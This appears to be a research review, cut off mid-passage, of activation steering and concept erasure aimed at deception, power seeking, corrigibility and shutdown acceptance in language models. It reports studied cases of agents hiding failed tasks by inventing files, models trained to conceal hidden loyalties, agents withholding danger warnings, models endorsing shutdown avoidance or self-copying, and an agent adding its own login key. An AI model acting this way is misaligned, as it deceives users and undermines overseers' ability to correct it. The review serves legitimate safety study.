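In 2026, steering with a single honesty direction led language models to admit failures they had been prompted to hide, lose games that reward lying, and warn other agents of a danger they could have kept secret. These are the best results so far for steering on deception. They clearly show that steering can make a model disclose more, but are weaker evidence that it removes the reason for deceiving.

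### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) built their steering direction from 50 scenarios in which a model reports on its own conduct. Each prompt gives the model a role and a specific failure from an earlier session, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. The two versions of each scenario differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect, and the model writes its own answer to each. An answer that leaves out the failure counts as dishonest even if every sentence in it is true.

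The researchers averaged the activations over each answer and trained a linear probe to separate honest answers from dishonest ones. The probe's weights, scaled to length 1, give the honesty direction *v*. A token with activation *h* then has an honesty reading ρ = *h*·*v*, and the probe also supplies a threshold *m* between dishonest and honest readings. The main method changes only the tokens that fall below the threshold:

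*h*′ = *h* + (*s* − ρ)*v* if ρ < *m*; otherwise *h*′ = *h*.

The target reading is *s* = μ + ασ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings for honest training answers, and α sets the strength.

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) later reused the direction for Qwen3.6-27B in *Four Bridges* and published its values: *m* is about 0.001, μ is 2.617 and σ is 0.549. The average token reading is about −1.9 when the model is instructed to lie. At α = 12, the target is 2.617 + 12 × 0.549 = 9.2, so the formula adds 11.1 times *v* to a token with that reading. A token with a reading of 0.5 is above the threshold, so the formula leaves it unchanged.

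Herbster and colleagues got their best results with this method at α = 36, where the target is 22.4. This target is more than eight times the average reading of an honest answer, and far beyond that of any honest answer in the training data. The method therefore pushes activations well past their normal honest state rather than returning them to it.

They compared this target method with uniform steering, which adds the same vector to every token, and with the mirror method. The mirror method reflects readings below the threshold to the same distance above it, so it barely moves tokens whose readings are just below the threshold. Another language model scored the answers to 112 new scenarios from 0 to 100 for honesty and for coherence.

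| Instruction and steering | Llama 3.3 70B: honesty | Llama 3.3 70B: coherence | Qwen3.6-27B: honesty | Qwen3.6-27B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest, no steering | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
| Deflect, no steering | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Deflect, uniform steering | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Deflect, target method | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Deflect, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

The side effects differed between the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Llama's score of 82.2 fell by 16.4 points with the target method, about 13 points with uniform steering, and 3.3 points with the mirror method. Many neutral tokens in Llama have readings below the threshold, so the target method also steered text unrelated to honesty. In Qwen, the target method changed the MMLU score by no more than about 0.6 points, but the threshold is still imperfect. When Casey and colleagues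 checked it on twelve prompts, the method steered 63% of generated tokens after an instruction to lie and 21% after an instruction to be honest.

Herbster and colleagues also used the same methods against prompts that made the models dismissive or abusive, traits that show in a text's tone. In Llama, the target method closed 77% of the gap between the bad and good prompts for honesty, 89% for compassion and 91% for freedom from abuse. In Qwen, the figures were 56%, 90% and 101%. The other two methods also closed the least of the gap for honesty in both models. The comparison is rough because the scoring scales differ, but it suggests that honesty is harder to steer than tone.

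### Honesty under other kinds of pressure

The same direction worked in several settings that Herbster and colleagues had not used to build it. On MASK, a benchmark for honesty under pressure, the target method raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 78.4% in Qwen. Uniform steering did about as well, at 77.1% and 78.8%. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) had already reported higher MASK scores in six of seven open-weight models when steering was spread over many layers, with its strength following a bell curve.

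Herbster and colleagues steered only the two impostors in *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors must fool their crewmates. Nobody tells the models to lie, but lying helps impostors win. In Llama, the crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. It also rose in Qwen. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, by contrast, turning down features labelled as deception did not stop the lies.

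Herbster and colleagues attribute the impostors' losses to honesty, arguing that steering had not measurably reduced the model's abilities. But Llama's MMLU score fell 16 points under the target method, and a less capable impostor would also lose more often. The mirror method's 80% is more convincing because Llama's score fell only about three points under that method.

They also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated topics. Its MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the honesty direction from the original model still worked after the fine-tuning and raised the score to 79.4%, making the model more honest than the original. But the fine-tuning had also raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%, and steering lowered this only to 24.2% with the target method and 20.8% with the mirror method.

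### Uncovering hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether honesty steering helps an investigator identify a model's hidden behaviour. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and then trained each version not to admit to it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right.

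The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 22.3% when it could also sample answers steered towards honesty. Steered models often admitted to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Other tools that used the model's internals helped with some types of model, but the best three tools needed no access to internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts, and the investigator succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs with them.

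Herbster and colleagues replaced the steering tool with their own and reported that the investigator then found the hidden behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. Sheshadri and colleagues had computed their honesty direction from one pair of transcripts and added it to every token. Herbster and colleagues used 50 pairs and steered selectively, so either change could explain the improvement.

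Their test covered only models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it. These models are the easier half of the benchmark, and a prompting tool had already scored 86.6% and 82.6% on them. The other half learned from example conversations. On the most secretive of these models, no tool in the original study beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The test therefore doesn't show whether the new steering method can do better on them.

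### A game in which silence can kill

Casey and colleagues tested the same honesty direction in a multiplayer game, with no instruction to deceive. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points, two agents sharing a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses a point. One agent learns which room is deadly and reads in its prompt that the others do not know it has this information. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 seconds to vote for a room.

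The study counts the informed agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. Staying silent and endorsing a plan that sends someone to the death room both count. Runs that combine honest and deceptive acts form a separate "mixed" category. Three language models labelled the messages without knowing who had sent them or which room was deadly, and fixed rules turned the labels into categories.

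In the steering experiment, Qwen3.6-27B played the informed agent and three copies of Gemma 4 31B played the others. Each condition had 49 runs. The last row of the table is for a version of Qwen that another team had fine-tuned to answer honestly.

| Condition | Deceptive | Mixed | Honest | Informed agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 86% | 6% | 8% | 1.80 |
| α = 0 | 67% | 16% | 16% | 1.76 |
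| α = 12 | 35% | 24% | 41% | 1.71 |
| α = 24 | 4% | 29% | 67% | 1.33 |
| α = 36 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 1.27 |
| Honesty training | 6% | 0% | 94% | 1.37 |

(At α = 0 the method still moves low readings up to the honest average, so it is a weak intervention.)

Steering steadily reduced deception and protected the other players. At least one of them entered the death room in 92% of unsteered runs, but in none at α = 36. With honesty training the figure was 22%, because the fine-tuned model gave terse warnings that the others doubted more often.

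The informed agent could have played well and still scored lower. If everyone avoids the death room, four agents share three food rooms, and they average only 1.5 points each even if they spread out as evenly as possible. The Gemma agents also responded faster than the informed agent, so they could take the safe rooms first. Casey and colleagues found no sign that steering impaired play, but cannot rule it out. They had capped the agent's private notes at 300 characters. In a replay without the cap, the model at α = 36 repeated a four-sentence block for 976 tokens, and the block then recurred in 14 consecutive turns.

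The "0% deception" result is also narrower than it sounds. It comes from one open-weight model in one game, and two of the researchers had worked on the original steering study. In the 42 deceptive runs without steering, the agent stayed silent or went along with someone else's dangerous plan 29 times and proposed the death room to another agent 13 times. The classifier put none of the runs in its category for false statements about the rooms or the agent's own knowledge. So the main change was that the agent started to volunteer a warning.

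A change of prompt had a similar effect on several stronger models. In a separate experiment with eight frontier models as the informed agent, 73% of runs were deceptive. Casey and colleagues then told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% in Claude Opus 5. It stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The number of runs with outright false statements rose from one to 42, mostly because agents denied having the secret when asked about it. The experiment did not include Qwen, so it is unclear whether steering would also stop lies told under direct questioning.

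### Agents that conceal failed tasks

*Before Agent Tells The Lie* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) studied a form of deception closer to everyday use. Qwen3-14B worked as an agent on tasks it could not complete properly, for instance because a download tool was broken or a file did not exist. It could report the problem or hide it, for example by inventing the missing file. The prompts did not tell it to deceive anyone.

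The researchers trained a detector on activations from before the agent's first clearly honest or deceptive act. The detector predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.894, or 0.904 when they excluded the last seven steps before that act. They then steered only the runs it flagged. To get the steering direction, they computed a difference of means between honest and deceptive runs for each of five types of task and averaged the results, which stops the most common type from dominating.

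Steering raised the share of honest outcomes in 500 test runs from 50.0% to 71.6%. The detector had flagged 264 runs, with these results:

| Outcome without steering | Runs flagged | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

The intervention corrected 56% of the deceptive runs it was applied to, but it also made 27% of the honest ones deceptive. An operator would have to weigh these new lies against the ones it prevents, particularly where most runs are already honest.

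All five types of task involved missing or inadequate information, so reporting a problem was always the honest answer. A direction that only made the agent give up sooner would therefore also score well. To rule this out, the researchers would need to steer the agent on tasks it can complete and check that it still finishes them and reports success.

### Weaker and negative results

Attempts to *induce* deception have been less successful. In *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning. In one experiment, they asked a model yes-or-no questions about simple facts, with and without a threat that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth. They computed the differences between the activations under the two prompts and took the direction along which these differences varied most. Directions found this way detected deception with 89% accuracy,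 but steering with them elicited deception only 40% of the time when the prompt did not ask for it.

This does not contradict the results from *Four Bridges*. Suppressing a behaviour in a situation that encourages it may be easier than inducing it in one that doesn't. Wang and colleagues also defined strategic deception more strictly, as cases where the model's reasoning acknowledges the truth and explains why departing from it serves a goal. A silent agent in *Four Bridges* would not have to meet that standard to count as deceptive.

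Results from small models are even less encouraging. In *Rift*, a direction distinguished lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but adding it in Qwen 2.5 1.5B did not produce coherent lies, and subtracting it restored the truth in none of eight cases. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a pilot in which steering towards dishonesty had negligible or inconsistent effects across models, which led to a new procedure for setting the steering strength. Eight cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and neither result rules out success with a better direction or strength.

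### Which explanations the controls rule out

The most basic alternative explanation is that any large disturbance would have reduced deception. Luo and colleagues tested for this with random directions in their work on sycophancy, but most of the deception studies did not.

| Study | Main comparison | Random directions | Check on other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and colleagues | The unsteered model, told to be honest or to deflect | None | Coherence and three tests of general ability |
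| Casey and colleagues | The unsteered model and a version trained for honesty | None | Whether the agent's messages and moves were valid |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An investigator without steering | None | Steered models made false admissions |
| Li and colleagues | The same tasks without steering | None | Whether flagged honest runs stayed honest |
| Luikham | The unsteered model | Six | Coherence |

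Luikham's results show why steering experiments need a comparison with random directions. In one set of runs, subtracting a random direction at a strength of 0.5 left deception scores between 89.0 and 92.8, depending on the direction. At a strength of 1.5, scores ranged from 76.8 to 92.5, so an arbitrary direction could lower the score by roughly 15 points. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* included a condition that randomised how the strength was spread across the layers, which tested where to steer, not which direction to use.

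Disturbance alone probably does not explain the largest effects. Steering in a random direction might stop an agent from deceiving, but it would not obviously make the agent name the right room in 45 of 49 games. Comparisons with random directions are more important for judging the smaller improvements, such as those on MASK.

### What changes when honesty steering works

Greater disclosure is the best-supported effect. In Herbster and colleagues' scenarios the model admitted failures it had been told to hide, and in *Four Bridges* it revealed the deadly room. One reason may be that steering weakens the instruction or hint that encourages secrecy. Herbster and colleagues' main results come from steering every token, including the prompt. With the target method, this raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 77 and Qwen's from 31 to 66. Steering only the answer tokens raised the scores to 42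 and 47. Much of the effect therefore depends on changing how the model processes the prompt. A model that deceives for reasons it learned in training would have no such instruction to weaken, although the results on fine-tuned models suggest that the direction can still help.

Steering may also make a model less agreeable, as it did in some of the sycophancy experiments. Casey and colleagues found that the informed agent pushed back on others' plans in 43% of runs without steering and 67% at the highest strength. Honest warnings require some of this disagreement, since telling the others to avoid a room can contradict their plan. But the model trained for honesty disclosed the deadly room just as often and pushed back in only 43% of runs. The extra disagreement was therefore not necessary for honesty and may be a side effect of the steering.

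There is little evidence that steering changes a model's aims. The misaligned version of Llama continued to give many misaligned answers after steering had restored its honesty. In one *Four Bridges* run at the highest strength, the agent still wrote in its private notes that it wanted a safe room to itself to maximise its score, and that announcing the deadly room would build trust. In a run at α = 12, the agent told the others to avoid the deadly room if possible, then later noted with satisfaction that one of them was heading there. The agent is prompted to write these notes, so they may not reflect its actual reasoning. Still, they are what one would expect if steering had changed the agent's methods but not its goal.

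*The Point of No Return* (2026) describes a method that intervenes closer to the decision to deceive. The method finds the sentence in a model's written reasoning where the model commits to deceiving, such as an investment adviser's conclusion that it should recommend the option with the higher commission. It then computes a direction from honest and deceptive versions of that sentence and adds it only at selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. This could help distinguish a change in the decision to deceive from a general increase in openness, at least when the model writes the decision down.

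A simpler missing test would ask a steered model about failures it had not committed. Every scenario Herbster and colleagues used to build their direction contains something to confess, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that their honesty steering produced false confessions. If Herbster and colleagues' direction did the same, it would be better described as a direction for admitting fault than for honesty.

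## Steering experiments on power seeking and related traits

There is much less direct evidence on power seeking than on sycophancy or honesty. Most experiments measure a model's answers to questions about influence or shutdown, and the closest thing to a test of actions is a set of text games from 2023. There seems to be no published test of whether activation steering changes how much access or control an agent acquires over a long task.

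### Power and morality in text games

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which a model plays text games by choosing actions. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the benchmark's power score is the sum of physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being, and social influence. The score can therefore include power that a player gains without talking about it.

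Zou and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights, called low-rank adapters, to push the activations of two Llama 2 models towards or away from immorality and power seeking. They used these adapters instead of adding a fixed direction to the activations. The table gives averages over 30 games.

| Intervention | 7B: reward | 7B: power | 7B: immorality | 13B: reward | 13B: power | 13B: immorality |
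|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplify both traits | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| Suppress both traits | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Suppression lowered power by 5% to 6% and barely reduced game reward. Amplification raised power by less than 2% in the smaller model and by only 0.1% in the larger one. These averages come without margins of error, so chance may account for some of the differences. A bigger problem is that the adapters targeted power seeking and immorality together. Stealing gives a player money and is also immoral, so a model that merely became more reluctant to steal would score lower on power too.

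The same study found that recognising power differs from being inclined to seek it. Directions that distinguished scenarios with more power from those with less tracked this inclination less well than directions built by instructing the model to behave in a certain way.

### Accepting correction and shutdown

The 2023 method from Panickssery and colleagues barely changed sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, but it worked better on corrigibility and "survival instinct". The second name is misleading, because a high score means the model accepts being shut down. Panickssery and colleagues tested both directions on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. They then asked similar questions without answer options, and GPT-4 rated the replies.

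| Trait and test | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility, multiple choice (0 to 1) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Corrigibility, free text (0 to 10) | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Accepting shutdown, multiple choice (0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Accepting shutdown, free text (0 to 10) | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |

Steering had the intended effect on both the multiple-choice and free-text tests, but the effect was much smaller in free text. For corrigibility, the difference in scores between adding and subtracting the direction was 71% of the multiple-choice scale and 24% of the free-text scale. For shutdown, the figures were 35% and 14%. The comparison is rough because one scale measures the probability of an answer and the other its content. Still, subtracting the corrigibility direction cut the probability of the corrigible answer by more than two thirds,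 while the free-text rating fell by only half a point.

The free-text ratings could have moved further. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on the shutdown questions instead, its rating went to 8.86 or 0.00, depending on which answers they trained it to give.

Later experiments have mostly repeated this kind of test on newer models. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) chose power seeking and corrigibility because they were among the easiest behaviours to steer. Steering raised the ratings of free-text answers, on a scale from 0 to 10, by 1.10 for power seeking in Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.68 for corrigibility in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering directions also tended to weaken the models' refusal of harmful requests, although removing one component from each direction largely prevented this.

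Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tried a more cautious method on a very small model. In each scenario, the model chose between KEEP, which leaves a process running, and STOP, which accepts its shutdown. The steering direction is the average of

*g* = ∇(*z*ₖₑₑₚ − *z*ₛₜₒₚ),

where the two *z* terms are the model's scores for the two answers and ∇ is the gradient, as in TCAV. Moving against this direction should favour STOP. A classifier first checks whether the prompt concerns a shutdown. If so, and if the model prefers KEEP, the procedure tries five strengths and accepts the weakest one that switches the answer without making other, invalid answers much more likely.

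Davaripour tested this on 96 new shutdown scenarios, each with the options in both orders. The method changed the answer in only two scenarios, each time for just one of the orders. It changed no answers on unrelated tasks. The model may have already preferred STOP in many scenarios, which would partly explain the low count, but the experiment gives little reason to think the method could enforce a shutdown.

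Prompts can have far larger effects. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave Qwen3-30B scenarios designed to elicit behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or copying itself. The model proposed or endorsed such behaviour in 81.69% of its answers when the prompt encouraged it to preserve its ability to act, and in 2.82% when the prompt forbade this. The study leaves activation steering to future work, so it does not show whether steering could match this effect.

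### Exploitation and deception

A model that gains power at other people's expense might exploit them openly, deceive them, or both. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tested whether steering can separate exploitation from deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They studied the "Dark Triad" personality traits, which are Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation), narcissism and psychopathy.

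To find relevant sparse autoencoder features, the researchers had the model respond to 140 statements from personality questionnaires, once as a manipulative person and once as a kind one. They chose the three features most characteristic of the manipulative answers. These features were labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". For comparison, they picked three other features by searching the labels for words such as "narcissistic".

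The experiments used five tests: a 27-item Dark Triad questionnaire, a 36-item empathy questionnaire, 12 short workplace and social scenarios, 20 moral dilemmas, and a six-item deception game. Each condition had five runs. The first two columns of results use a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores are darker. The last two columns give the share of dilemmas in which the model endorsed harm, for a small or a large benefit.

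| Condition | Scenarios | Dark Triad questionnaire | Harm for small benefit | Harm for large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |
| Chosen by answers, strength 0.2 | 1.60 | 2.72 | 18% | 40% |
| Chosen by answers, strength 0.4 | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% | 50% |
| Chosen by answers, strength −0.4 | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% | 36% |
| Chosen by label, strength 0.4 | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% | 56% |
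| Prompt to be Machiavellian | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% | 50% |

At a strength of 0.4, the features chosen by answers made the model more willing to report a colleague's error for its own advantage (from 2.00 to 4.00), claim credit for a team's work (2.00 to 4.00) and retaliate against an insult (2.00 to 3.40). Callousness on the empathy questionnaire rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while the score for understanding other people's emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. But scores stayed at 1.00 on both scenarios labelled as deception, which involved letting a colleague take the blame and hiding a car's defect from a buyer.

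Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on separate mechanisms, perhaps because safety training has specifically targeted deception. They did not test a version of the model without that training.

A floor effect is another possible explanation, since 1.00 is the lowest possible score and the exploitation items started higher. But the Machiavellian prompt must have raised at least one of the two deception items above 1, assuming that the model answered every item. The average over the 12 scenarios was 4.83 under that prompt, and if both deception items had stayed at 1, it could have been at most (10 × 5 + 2 × 1)/12 = 4.33. Steering with one of the three features also raised a different item, about ignoring bullying, from 1.00 to 2.00. The deception items may still have needed stronger steering than the others.

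The deception game is a poor test of the separation, though its results seem to support it. The model saw the payoffs of two options and recommended one to a trusting partner as the better choice for the partner. Its answers were the same in every condition, even under the Machiavellian prompt. It still recommended option B when the researchers swapped the payoffs, so its answers don't measure its willingness to lie.

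That leaves two items, and the result also depends on what counts as deception. Steering made the model more willing to let a misunderstanding that benefited it continue (from 2.00 to 3.60), which the researchers classed as exploitation. It also made the model endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which they classed as a moral dilemma. Both are deception if the word covers omissions. Steering therefore affected some antisocial answers more than others, but the experiment doesn't show that it left deception unaffected.

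Berg and Lulla report a main effect size of 10.62, where researchers usually call 0.8 large, but the scenario score rose by only 0.77 points on the five-point scale. They divided this rise by the variation between runs, which was very small because each run repeated the same 12 questions and the answers hardly changed. The large effect size shows that the change was repeatable, but not that it would extend to other situations.

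The averages also don't support the researchers' claim that the three features reinforce one another. Steering them separately raised the scenario score by 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which adds up to slightly more than the effect of steering all three together. The moral dilemma results are even harder to interpret, because steering in either direction made the model endorse more harm. Some of that increase could come from disturbing the model, and there was no comparison with random features to rule this out.

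### When steering one trait brings out another

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, deliberately created links between traits and tested whether steering one would bring out the other. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Quanquer, is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. Another explains science in the style of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships, and a third loves owls and acacia trees.

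The researchers computed a direction for the first trait only, such as an interest in quantum mechanics. They used the persona vector method, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 for traits such as "evil". The model answers questions under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and another model discards answers that don't follow the prompt. The direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of remaining answers.

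Steering with this direction could produce the first trait in every answer. It also produced the second trait in up to 90% of answers for Quanquer, 70% for the rubber duck and 60% for the owl lover. The same steering did not produce the second trait in a model that had not been trained on the documents. Steering towards an interest in physics could therefore produce answers that expressed a wish to conquer humanity, but only after training had linked the two traits.

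Hahm and colleagues tested whether the second trait appeared because the two directions overlapped. They computed a direction for the second trait and projected it out of the steering direction, which left the two perpendicular. The second trait still appeared in up to 80%, 60% and 70% of answers respectively. Later layers may have learned to produce the second trait whenever the first is strongly present, which would explain why removing it from the steering direction did not eliminate it. The study did not investigate the mechanism.

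These percentages are the highest across many layers and strengths, and the effect appeared only within limited ranges of both. They also seem to be based on about ten answers per setting. But the result still shows that perpendicular directions don't guarantee specificity. A developer has to check other behaviours directly, and some links may be hard to anticipate. In a related experiment, the researchers used one set of documents to link the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships and another to link discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Fine-tuning the model on the rubber-duck style alone then led it to recommend whisky.

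Suppressing a persona vector for "evil" might also reduce power seeking if malice and a desire for control go together in the training data. However, an agent can give itself administrator rights to finish a job faster without showing any malice, and suppressing "evil" might have no effect on that behaviour.

### What an adequate test would measure

Questionnaires about power provide some indirect evidence, since a model that gives power-seeking answers may also act that way in some settings. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* obtains contrasting answers to its "power-seeking inclination" questionnaire partly by instructing the model to respond as "someone who actively seeks to maximize their power and influence". The resulting direction may represent talking like an ambitious person. An agent, however, could seek power as a means to an ordinary goal without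 making any statement about wanting power.

Steering with the features that Berg and Lulla chose by label raised the model's Dark Triad score but did not change its choices in the scenarios. The scenarios did not test actions either, because the prompt presented them as a personality questionnaire and required a single-digit reply.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer. Each agent worked through ten tasks in one continuous session, with up to 25 turns per task. The study counted the resources, permissions and control an agent acquired beyond what a task required, such as when it added its own login key while configuring remote access. The study did not steer the models, but researchers could use the same set-up to compare an agent with and without steering.

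The main obstacle to a steering experiment would be that power seeking was rare. Azarm and colleagues estimated that it occurred in between 0% and 5.56% of tasks, after correcting for errors by the model that judged the sessions. People confirmed 40 cases in 2,800 tasks, or about six per model. If steering halved one model's count, the difference would be about three cases, which could easily be chance. A steering experiment would need many more tasks, or situations more likely to elicit power seeking. Azarm and colleagues also consider their sessions short and suggest tasks that last days or weeks, which would give an agent time to accumulate control.

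The test would also have to distinguish restraint from a loss of ability. Grok 4 Fast had a power-seeking rate of zero, but it gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43% of its tasks. Steering that only made an agent give up sooner would look equally successful. A steered agent should still finish its work and obtain the permissions it needs. A comparison with random directions is necessary here too.

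The same action can also have different purposes in different contexts. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of agents, classes an attack on another agent as power seeking if the attacker already has enough resources, and as self-preservation if it needs them to survive. A count of attacks would combine power seeking with self-preservation.

Resistance to shutdown and correction needs to be measured separately from power seeking. In Azarm and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 had a power-seeking rate of only about 1%, yet it rejected 60% to 70% of security alerts that told it to abandon its task, even though they contained the correct code. Its stated reason was that the alerts were attempts to trick it. Steering with a direction that reduces resource acquisition might not change this behaviour, and steering the agent to obey every alert could make it easier for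 an attacker to stop it.

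## Whether erasing a concept removes the behaviour

Steering affects a model only while it is being applied. Erasure could be more permanent, because a model that no longer represents deception should not go back to deceiving. Erasure can succeed in three senses. A newly trained probe may fail to find the concept in the activations. The model may stop showing the behaviour in situations where it used to. Or the model may lose the capacity altogether, so that neither a new prompt nor a little further training brings the behaviour back.

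Erasing a concept may stop a probe from detecting it, stop the behaviour, or remove the model's ability to produce the behaviour, but one of these outcomes doesn't guarantee the others. A probe may fail because the model stores the concept in a form the probe can't read, while later layers still use it. A model may stop lying because it no longer processes the instruction to lie, although it could still lie. Mathematical guarantees exist only for the first outcome, and only for linear probes.

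### What linear erasure guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activation. They measured performance by convex losses, which include the losses normally used to train probes. One half of the proof is short. By a standard inequality, a linear classifier's loss on a set of activations is at least as high as it would be if each activation were replaced by the average for its class. If all the class averages are equal, the classifier would then see the same point every time and could only guess. (Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a lopsided distribution can still leave a threshold that beats chance.)

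A concept that is either present or absent has only two averages, so erasing it takes a rank-one change, which alters activations along one direction however many thousand dimensions they have. Projecting out the difference of means, as in the first section, is enough. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", reaches the same result with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For a two-valued concept, its formula reduces to

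*x*′ = *x* − [*w*·(*x* − μ) / (*w*·*v*)] *v*,

where *v* is the difference of means, μ is the overall average and *w* is the direction of the best linear classifier. The method moves activations along *v* but uses *w* to decide how far.

Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on part of speech, which ordinary software can label. They erased it from the input to every layer of several language models, then measured how well the models predicted text. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better.

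| Model | No erasure | Random directions erased | Part of speech erased | Guessing from word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions did almost nothing, so the models rely on part of speech. The result for Pythia 12B is harder to interpret, because after the erasure it did worse than guessing from word frequency. Losing part-of-speech information alone should not make a model that bad, so the erasure probably disrupted other things too. A cruder projection method did even more damage, raising the loss of LLaMA 7B to 3.24. Using only that method, the researchers would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

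Another study of a concrete concept, *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tested whether the erased direction also controls the output. It used LEACE to find a single dimension for whether an English verb is singular or plural. That dimension held a large share of the information about number, and changing an activation along it could switch the number of the verb that two language models produced. The same approach failed to control grammatical gender in French. So even for clearly defined grammatical concepts, finding the erasable direction doesn't always give control over the output.

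A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only linear information. Suppose that activations with a concept are (0, 0) or (1, 1), equally often, and activations without it are (0, 1) or (1, 0), equally often. Both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so a linear probe cannot detect the concept, but checking whether the two coordinates match reveals it every time. A language model contains many non-linear steps that could make such a check. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can remove all non-linear information about a concept without damaging other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data are generated.

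Another problem is that completely erasing a concept can require erasing information correlated with it. In an example from Guerner and colleagues, a language uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then determines its number, so removing all information about number would require removing the verb's identity too. Likewise, if most of the lies in a data set are about money, completely erasing deception would require removing some of what the model represents about money.

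### Why a hundred removals need not mean a hundred dimensions

An older method seems to show that deception occupies a great many directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to detect a concept, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and trains another classifier on what remains. It repeats this until new classifiers do no better than chance.

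*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) applied INLP to deception in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Making deception unreadable took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B, and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers conclude that the models contain many directions related to deception, and suspect that more capable models have more.

Boxo and colleagues used a fairly narrow definition of deception. They took multiple-choice questions from subjects such as marketing, nutrition and business ethics, and told each model to write a persuasive argument for a particular answer. They counted the argument as deceptive only if the answer was wrong. The classifiers used the activation at the end of the argument. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be true deception, since a school debater does the same.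 A classifier could also succeed by recognising that an argument is weak.

Even with perfect labels, the number of rounds would not measure how many dimensions deception fills. In the toy model from the first section, the average activation is (3, 1) with the concept and (1, 1) without it, which gives a mean difference of (2, 0). Suppose that both groups scatter around their averages with this covariance matrix:

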